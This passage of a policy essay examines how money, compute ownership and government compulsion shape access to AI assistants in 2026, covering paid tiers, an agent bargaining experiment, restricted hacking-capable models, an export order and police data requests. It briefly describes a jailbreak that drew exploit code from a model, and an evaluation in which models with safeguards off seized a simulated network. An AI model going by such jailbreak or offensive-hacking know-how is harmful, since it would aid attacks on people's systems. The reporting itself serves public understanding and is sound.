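Landlords can use software to act together too. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it let competing landlords share private data and align their prices. RealPage denied wrongdoing. If the allegation is right, coordinating was easier for landlords than for tenants on strike, because each landlord could earn more by following the recommendation, while striking tenants risk losing their homes.

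## Whether money and official position buy better AI

An AI assistant helps a tenant less if her landlord can buy a better one. In 2025, as Karpathy observed, money could not buy a better ChatGPT, but by late 2026 it could. OpenAI and Anthropic both give paying customers stronger models than free users, and their expensive plans include far more use of the best models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models, from weakest to strongest, are Luna, Sol and Astra. Anthropic's Claude models are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. The table combines OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Anthropic's list of plans, and Claude prices from AI Toolbox.

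| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Luna | Haiku and Sonnet |
| $8 | Luna, with more messages | No such plan |
| $20 | Sol, and a little Astra for work tasks | Adds Opus; Fable costs extra |
| $100 | Adds Astra in ordinary chats | Adds Fable, for up to half of weekly use |
| $200 | More Astra | Same models, twice the weekly use |
| $500 | Most use, and much faster Astra | No such plan |

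OpenAI's $20 plan gives some access to its best model. *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that the plan covers 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for Luna. Notebookcheck reported that ordinary chats have a weekly limit of 50 Astra messages on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. So a tenant with $20 could save Astra for her most important letter. On Claude's $20 plan, she would have to pay for each use of Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

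How much worse off she is with the cheaper model depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 41.3 percent on a test built from real freelance projects, almost twice Opus's 21.3 percent. In head-to-head comparisons of office work, however, Opus scored slightly higher, 1,800 to 1,785. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz 2026) finds Fable no better than Opus for most everyday purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Answering an eviction notice is probably an everyday task by this standard, while a lawsuit with 40,000 documents is not. These comparisons leave out free users, who get neither model.

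### What more computing adds

Customers can also pay for a model to work longer on the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran an earlier version, Fable 5.1, at five levels of effort. The highest level produced 11 times as much text as the lowest and raised the model's score on a combined set of tests from 58 to 66. Five leading models from three companies scored between 61 and 66 at the highest level, so the choice of effort level could affect a customer's results more than the choice of company.

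Going from the second-highest effort to the highest raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76, or 38 percent, for one extra point. OpenAI warns users that more effort doesn't always give a better result, and says Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort. Waiting longer for an answer therefore won't always make up for using a weaker model.

LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) finds the newer Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the average test task at maximum effort takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54, more than a month of the $20 plan.

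This kind of spending helps far more with some problems than others. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, in about 32 hours for roughly $1,000, according to EPRINC's *LLM Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). A landlord's company could easily spend $1,000 on a legal question, while a tenant might have to skip the rent to do so, but few rental disputes involve a question as hard as that conjecture.

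### One tenant and one company

The table roughly compares a subscriber and a large firm that each spend 1 percent of their income on AI. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose one agent reads 500,000 tokens of leases, letters and court rulings and writes 50,000 tokens of notes and drafts. Each run then costs $6, with $4 for reading and $2 for writing, before any discounts for text the model has already processed. Everything else in the table is invented.

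| | Tenant | Property company |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $2,000 | $50 million |
| Spending on AI | $20 | $500,000 |
| Agent runs at $6 each | 3 | About 83,000 |
| Disputes under way | 1 | 10,000 |
| Runs per dispute | 3 | About 8 |

The company can afford about 28,000 times as many runs as the tenant, but less than three times as many per dispute. If it spent the same amount on each dispute, the tenant might not be at much of a disadvantage. She might do even better with a $20 subscription that includes Opus than by paying for Fable by the token.

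But the company can spend more on some tenants' cases than on others. If her case could set a precedent, the company can put 1,000 agents on it for $6,000, just over 1 percent of its monthly AI budget. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents on one job. Money helps most when a case involves a lot of material or many possible arguments. If the case involves ten years of maintenance records from 200 buildings, the company's agents can read 500 million tokens, while her three can read 1.5 million. Nearly all of the 1,000 agents would be a waste of money in a dispute over whether a notice gave 30 days or 28.

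It isn't clear yet whether large companies are getting more from AI than small ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the largest American firms were the most likely to use AI at the end of 2025. But a firm with 5,000 employees is more likely than a firm with five to have somebody who uses AI, even if AI matters less to its business. Allen concludes that adoption figures can't show whether AI favours large firms or helps small ones catch up.

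### When unequal agents bargain

Kulveit expected a person's cheap AI representative to lose to a company's expensive one, but had no experiment to test this. Anthropic has since run one among its own staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. In the version of the market where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

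Anthropic also ran versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Haiku. On average, sellers with Opus earned about $2.70 more for the same item and buyers with Opus paid about $2.50 less, each roughly a fifth of the $12 median price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

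The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice, and they rated their deals as fair about as often as people with Opus did. This is a problem for Krier's hope that competition will keep agents loyal and good, because customers leave a bad provider only if they can tell it is bad. Suppose a woman spends $1,000 a month through her agent and loses 3 percent of that to worse prices because the model is weaker. The $30 she loses each month is more than a $20 subscription costs, but she never sees the prices a better agent would have got.

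*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that stronger language models generally got better deals for their side when bargaining over 100 real products, including phones, cars and homes. Some agents made obvious mistakes, such as agreeing to pay more than the buyer's budget.

An agent's speed can matter as well as its skill. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents chose among businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. OpenAI sells speed separately. Its fastest version of Astra comes with some large organisations' contracts and with the $500 plan, where it uses up the included allowance at eight times the standard rate.

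These results support Kulveit's prediction about who loses, though the losses were modest. Anthropic's employees were trading small items with colleagues, and any agent could refuse a bad deal, which limited the weaker side's losses. A tenant in court can't walk away so easily. None of the experiments tested one person's cheap agent against a company with a thousand expensive ones, which is the case Kulveit worries about most.

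### Who owns the computers

A small number of companies own most of the large computers that run AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 of these machines. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. About three-quarters of the power was in the United States. The data covered only part of the world's AI computing, so the exact shares are uncertain.

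The companies that own AI data centers are still building more. In early 2026, Amazon told investors it would make about $200 billion in capital investments that year. Alphabet, which owns Google, forecast $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. The low end of these plans totals about $490 billion, though not all of it goes to AI. That is about as much as two billion people would spend in a year on $20-a-month subscriptions.

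Amazon and Google rent much of their computing capacity to others, and some of it ends up running personal assistants. But when capacity is short, the owner and the AI company that rents from it decide who gets priority. Anthropic gives priority at busy times to customers on its $100 and $200 plans. It had also planned to remove Fable 5 from all its subscriptions because it feared running short of compute. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from an OpenAI model forced the company to change course. Anthropic kept Fable 5 in the $100 and $200 plans, while $20 subscribers received a one-time credit and then had to pay by use.

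### Falling prices and copied models

Competition also keeps bringing prices down. In September, Anthropic began charging 75 percent less for text that Claude has already processed (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In November, it cut Fable's main prices by 20 percent (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. Despite the September price cut, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as much. The best results may therefore stay expensive while any given level of quality becomes cheaper. In July, about six weeks after Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's new Opus 5 performed better at a lower average cost per task, $2.34 compared with $3.14 for Fable 5.

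The price difference between companies can be much larger. On one set of business tests, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek but cost more than 100 times as much per task, at $3.48 compared with 3 cents (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*).

Distillation, or training small models to imitate large ones, also helps cheap models catch up. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He says that innovations in AI spread within months, but also that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. Both claims can be true, because the value of a lead depends on the dispute. If skill helps only up to a point, the tenant needs a model that is good enough, and she will soon be able to afford one. If more skill always helps, she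 may always be a few months behind. Companies could also lobby for a ban on distillation, and a ban would slow the fall in prices.

### Models that money alone can't buy

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematical problems. The solutions cost $2,000 in tokens, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that found them (Vidmar, 2026, *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*). Anthropic likewise used an unreleased version of Claude to improve a longstanding result related to the Riemann hypothesis. An AI company can always use a new model before its customers can, while it finishes testing. In some fields it also decides who may use the model after testing.

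In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public*.

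Later versions follow the same pattern. In the public version of Fable 5.2, a less capable model answers questions on certain hacking and biology topics, but security teams and life-science researchers can apply for fuller access. OpenAI has a similar approval programme, Daybreak, and released GPT-6 Astra first to business customers already in it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

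These limits have a good safety case. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that runs phones and hospitals. Defenders have to repair all of them, because an attacker may need only one. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start before the repairs are ready. Giving defenders the model first protects millions of people who never use it, because they receive the repaired software. Zuckerberg, who opposes most limits on public access, also wants the government to get new models early for this purpose.

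The limits make little difference to most users. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards would affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A tenant asking about her lease would almost never encounter them. If her landlord's company had access to Mythos, it would get no better legal advice than she gets from Fable.

Even so, private companies are deciding whose software to protect first and whom to trust. Apple is an obvious choice. A small charity that keeps the names of undocumented migrants on an old server may need the help more, but it has to know the programme exists, apply and wait. Activists who suspect the police have put spyware on their phones might get answers from a weaker model, while a police contractor passes the checks and gets the stronger one. Companies could later use the same procedure to restrict other abilities, such as political persuasion, where keeping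 a model from the public would affect the balance of power much more directly.

### What the government learns first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027.

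The reason for secrecy is even stronger here than with ordinary software flaws, because replacing cryptography takes years. It is built into browsers, bank cards and machines that nobody has updated for a decade. Publishing the details now would help anyone who wants to read other people's messages.

But the US National Security Agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, and it can use the same weakness for either job. Until the companies say which algorithms are affected, a journalist abroad can't tell whether her messages are at risk, and no assistant available to her can find out. Limiting the details to a few companies and governments may be the safest choice available, but it depends on those governments using the time to repair systems rather than break into them.

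Zuckerberg accepts this kind of official advantage. He writes that people in a free society have tools they can use for good or harm, while the police and military have more weapons and intelligence. He expects the same with AI. He says the authorities will get far more intelligence from the same models because they have more compute, and that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". He proposes that AI companies give the government versions of new models that are still in training, and provide engineers to help use them.

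This is a large concession from someone who wants AI to protect people from their government. He could reply that the public as a whole would still have more compute. Suppose 300 million people have assistants with one unit of compute each, and the authorities have 10 million units. The public has 30 times as much as the authorities, but a person who faces them alone has only one unit. More than 10 million people would have to act together to have the advantage.

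Zuckerberg's argument also treats the police and the military as defenders, which is reasonable when they protect a hospital from hackers. But if a government uses them against its critics, the extra compute and better models help it do so. The essay's main safeguards against this are private assistants and a general commitment to empowering individuals.

### Whether cheap hacking gives small groups power

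Hacking is the strongest challenge to the view that AI can't give ordinary people coercive power, because one skilled person can do a great deal of damage without an army or factory. If AI supplies the skill cheaply, a small group might be able to force a company or government to give in.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has strong evidence that skilled hacking by AI is now cheap. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026), it reported that both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

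The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, but customers who pay $20 or even $500 a month still don't have permission to use a version without safeguards. This restriction may not last, because other developers could release similar models with weaker safeguards, and users can remove safeguards from open-weight models.

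Being able to disrupt an organisation doesn't mean being able to make it do what you want. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and put its tax and customs systems out of action for weeks. The new president declared a national emergency. Conti demanded $10 million, then $20 million, urged Costa Ricans to press their government to pay, and threatened to overthrow it. The government refused to pay and stayed in office, and Conti broke up within weeks.

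Many companies pay ransoms, so hackers can win money. Lasting concessions are harder to win because the threat has to last too, and once defenders find and repair a flaw, the attackers need another one. The crowd in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how people won the vote had much the same problem, since it could threaten the elite one year but perhaps not the next. It could still win a lasting right because it acted openly and people had reason to think it might return. Hackers usually have to stay anonymous, which makes it difficult for them to negotiate, prove that they will keep a bargain or take public office.

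Suppose the tenants used AI to shut down their landlord's payment system. He might lose a week's rent, but he would still own the building. Some tenants might go to prison, and the group would lose the public sympathy that had been one of its best resources. Gaining the power to govern would be even harder, because anyone who shut down a tax office would still need people willing to collect taxes.

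Hacking can still help someone who is already close to taking power. An officer with a few loyal battalions might use it to cut communications for one night, when confusion matters most. A government can also order its hackers to attack people abroad, and the hackers need not fear arrest by its police. In both cases, cheap AI adds to the soldiers or official protection the attacker already has.

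## How governments can cut off, read or change a personal assistant

A resident who relies on an AI agent to bargain with a factory may find her account closed on the morning of the negotiation. Her provider may have acted for its own reasons or under government pressure. *State compulsion* is legal or informal government pressure that makes a provider cut off users, hand over their data or change a model. The table shows how this works in the United States, where the largest providers are based.

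| Government power | Main routes | What the provider can do | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| End access | Export controls, sanctions | Seek a licence, negotiate, sue | Sue or use another model |
| Obtain records | Subpoena, search warrant, national security order | Reject or challenge the request, warn the user, store less | Challenge it, if she knows about it |
| Change the model | Contract terms, conditions on release | Refuse and risk losing the contract or the release, sue | Use another model, if she notices |

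### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 that Friday evening, it received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

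Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. A quick check might not have helped much, even if it had caught 99 percent of foreign nationals. If 200 million of them had used Fable 5, two million would still have got through, each a possible breach of the order.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a *jailbreak* (a way to get round a model's safeguards) that Sacks said gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw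 Fable 5, and issued the order only after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tested could do that, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

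OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the Italian privacy regulator. The American order was therefore not quite the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, although the research firm Gartner said it was, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Italian order affected users in one country, while the American order affected users everywhere, most of whom had no vote in American elections.

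### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

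Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two legal provisions the letter cited. One allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does little to explain why a Canadian civilian should be prevented from asking an assistant about her lease.

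The order also depends on treating the use of a model as an export. Giving someone a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, clearly transfers the technology, but Fable 5 users only send questions and get answers, and never see the weights. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

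Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the likely reply that access gives away some of the technology because foreign companies can use it for distillation. The essay calls this reply weak because export rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreign nationals in the United States, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. Another theory is that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This theory supports blocking those answers better than it supports banning all foreign users.

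Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible at first sight, and much stronger than the Pentagon's case against Anthropic earlier in the year. The Commerce Department withdrew the order before a court had settled whether it was legal, so the department could try issuing a similar one.

### How access came back

On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies, along with their foreign employees, could use it again. DW reported that the administration did not explain how it would vet the partners. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for a few days these organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could use neither model.

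Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. According to 9to5Mac, his letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and computing power for their own research.

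Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for it, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. In over 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A woman fixing her website may therefore get help from a weaker model because of an order she never saw.

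### Who gets the next model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of customers, all of whom needed government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI executives say in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 (Fortune, 2026).

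On July 17, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest AI models. AI companies had previously made these decisions themselves through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of the report, relies on anonymous sources. One of them said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

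The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's earlier public statement, reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Even if every later request was voluntary, OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused one.

In his executive order of June 2, President Trump asked companies to let the government test new models before release, and said that this did not create a licensing requirement. Officials finished the detailed framework in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a 30-day review period before release and says that the framework excludes open models. The framework does not clearly define which other models it covers. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

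*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning research group Center for American Progress, warns that the president could secretly give the newest models to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold them from the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened. Some researchers on the right have similar worries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary approval system, and the James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions becomes a political tool for later administrations.

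Most people would lose little from a 30-day review, and testing may protect them from hackers. Choosing who gets early access is more dangerous. A political party or property company with a much better model for a month could use it in a dispute while its opponents waited. The opponents might never learn that it had the model.

A permit scheme without a law behind it may survive if nobody challenges it in court. OpenAI complied with the government's request, and customers left off the list may not know whom to sue. A writer for Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly stop any such scheme, which may be true if somebody does challenge it.

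### Requests for users' records

American police can usually get a user's name, email address and payment details from a provider with a subpoena, often without a judge's approval. They generally need a search warrant to read the user's conversations, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one. Providers may also disclose data in a life-threatening emergency, and the government has separate powers for national security investigations.

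OpenAI's reports show a steep rise in such requests from a very low start.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for account details |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 29 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 |

Over two years, content requests rose about 18-fold and requests for account details about 21-fold. Emergency requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

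User growth explains only part of this. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled, from 400 million when Karpathy wrote in 2025 to about 800 million by that autumn. Content requests rose from 13 in late 2024 to 75 a year later, whereas doubling would have brought them to only 26. Police may also have learned that ChatGPT keeps useful records.

Government requests for data from AI assistants are still rare. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one for every 9.5 million weekly users. Google and Meta have each reported well over 100,000 government requests for data in a single half-year.

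In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 2 government requests for content and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for account details and provided data for 7. OpenAI provided data for 62 of its 75 content requests and 146 of its 224 requests for account details. Anthropic received too few requests for a fair comparison, and a company that provides no data may have resisted or had none to provide.

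These figures leave out national security requests, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. The top of that range is more than three times the number of ordinary content requests.

A government request for a user's data may reveal more if the user has a personal assistant. An agent that reads a tenant's email, monitors her bank account and plans a rent strike can leave a record of all three with one company. A lawyer can usually refuse to tell the police what a client said in confidence, but an AI provider has no general right to do the same.

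### The first known warrant for prompts

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of websites that shared images of child sexual abuse. The administrator had told an undercover agent about two prompts he gave ChatGPT and the replies. The investigators used the warrant to request that OpenAI identify the account that sent those prompts and provide its other conversations and payment data, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

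Police usually name a suspect and ask for his records, but in this case they already had the words and asked who had typed them into ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, finds this warrant suitably narrow because it sought one person whom the police already had good reason to suspect, but she worries about later ones. American judges have approved warrants for the names of everyone who searched Google for a particular term, and a similar warrant could be used to identify people who had consulted ChatGPT about a protest or an abortion.

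Suppose police investigating damage to a building ask for the names of everyone who mentioned its address to an AI assistant in the past month. The list might contain one vandal, 120 tenants discussing a rent strike, and a few delivery drivers. Even if the police charge only the vandal, they now know who is organising the strike. Some tenants may drop out if they expect this to happen.

A provider can ask a court to narrow such a warrant or throw it out. It can also stop keeping the data, as Google did with Android users' location history after many police requests. But AI companies have reasons to keep more data, since an assistant that remembers its user is more helpful. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days as a safety measure, so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and this gives police more data to request.

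A user can challenge a government request for her conversations only if she finds out about it. Anthropic promises to notify users unless it believes the law forbids notice or there is an emergency, but a court can order a provider to keep a request secret. If prosecutors later charge her, she can ask the judge to exclude the evidence, though by then the police have already read her conversations.

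### Rules about what a model may say

China goes furthest in regulating the output of AI systems. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A 2024 technical standard explains how companies should test their models. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. The company therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the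 subject altogether.

The 2023 rules also combine all three powers over an assistant. If a provider finds illegal content, it must remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If it finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must keep the records, report that person, and warn them, restrict their use or cut them off. A Chinese provider can hardly refuse, because it cannot legally offer its service without the government's consent. Users cannot expect a court to overrule the censors. People abroad have more options because they can retrain China's open-weight models. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the original avoided.

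Democracies have pressured AI companies too. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, India's government advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after an industry outcry. The quick reversal suggests that public criticism can work where companies are free to complain.

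In the United States, the First Amendment makes it difficult for the government to order a company to change a model's political opinions. The government can more easily influence models as a customer. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Companies could still sell other models to the public, but some may prefer not to maintain two versions.

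The Center for American Progress article also warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content before allowing its release, though it doesn't say that they have. If they did, users might not notice, just as people in Anthropic's market experiment mostly didn't notice that they had the weaker agent. A tenant whose assistant became slightly more cautious about rent strikes would have even less to compare it with than those people did.

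### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts for national security work banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The following month he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

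Anthropic, like the CAPSAT soldiers in Madagascar, refused before anyone had used its work in a way it opposed. But a government can replace a supplier more easily than an army. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day, according to the Center for American Progress.

The government made the two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both. On August 27, the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law, calling the government's record "slim". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, two to one.

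Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it doesn't work as the government needs. The majority held that good motives make no difference, because the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

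Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority's reasoning also applies well to ordinary users' dependence on AI. The Pentagon feared relying on a model that a company could alter against the Pentagon's wishes. A tenant with a $20 subscription relies on such a model too, but she can only cancel, whereas the Pentagon could ban the supplier.

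The ruling left the Pentagon's ban in place. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

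### How well providers and users could resist

People who trust competition and the courts to keep assistants loyal could point out that providers can refuse, publish and sue, judges can block orders, and customers can switch. All of these happened in 2026, with mixed results.

When Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, officials had to act openly by issuing a formal order, which people could examine and challenge. But the company could not refuse for long. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently been valued at $965 billion. Investors would be wary of a company whose best product the government might switch off at any time. Anthropic said it still disagreed with the order, but it complied and then offered the government closer cooperation.

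Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the confidential order on the day it arrived, and that a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg. The letter itself became public four days later, so lawyers could examine its legal basis during the shutdown. Publicity can't help when a provider quietly agrees to an informal request, or when the law forbids the provider to mention a warrant.

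Anthropic won in court in California, but the final ruling took six months, and the company lost in Washington a month later. Lawsuits helped users less. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the Fable 5 order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. A week later the government lifted the controls after negotiations with Anthropic. Both the lawsuit and the negotiated end to the controls would have come too late for a tenant with an eviction hearing on June 15.

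She could have switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were still available and could probably have handled an eviction notice. For most people, the shutdown was therefore an inconvenience. It would have been worse for someone whose agent had spent months on a complicated case, or if the order had covered every leading American model.

In that case, users could turn to Chinese models or run a model at home. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some purposes. Users of Moonshot's own service would be exposed to compulsion by the Chinese state instead of the American one. That could affect advice about a protest at a Chinese embassy, though perhaps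 not advice about a lease.

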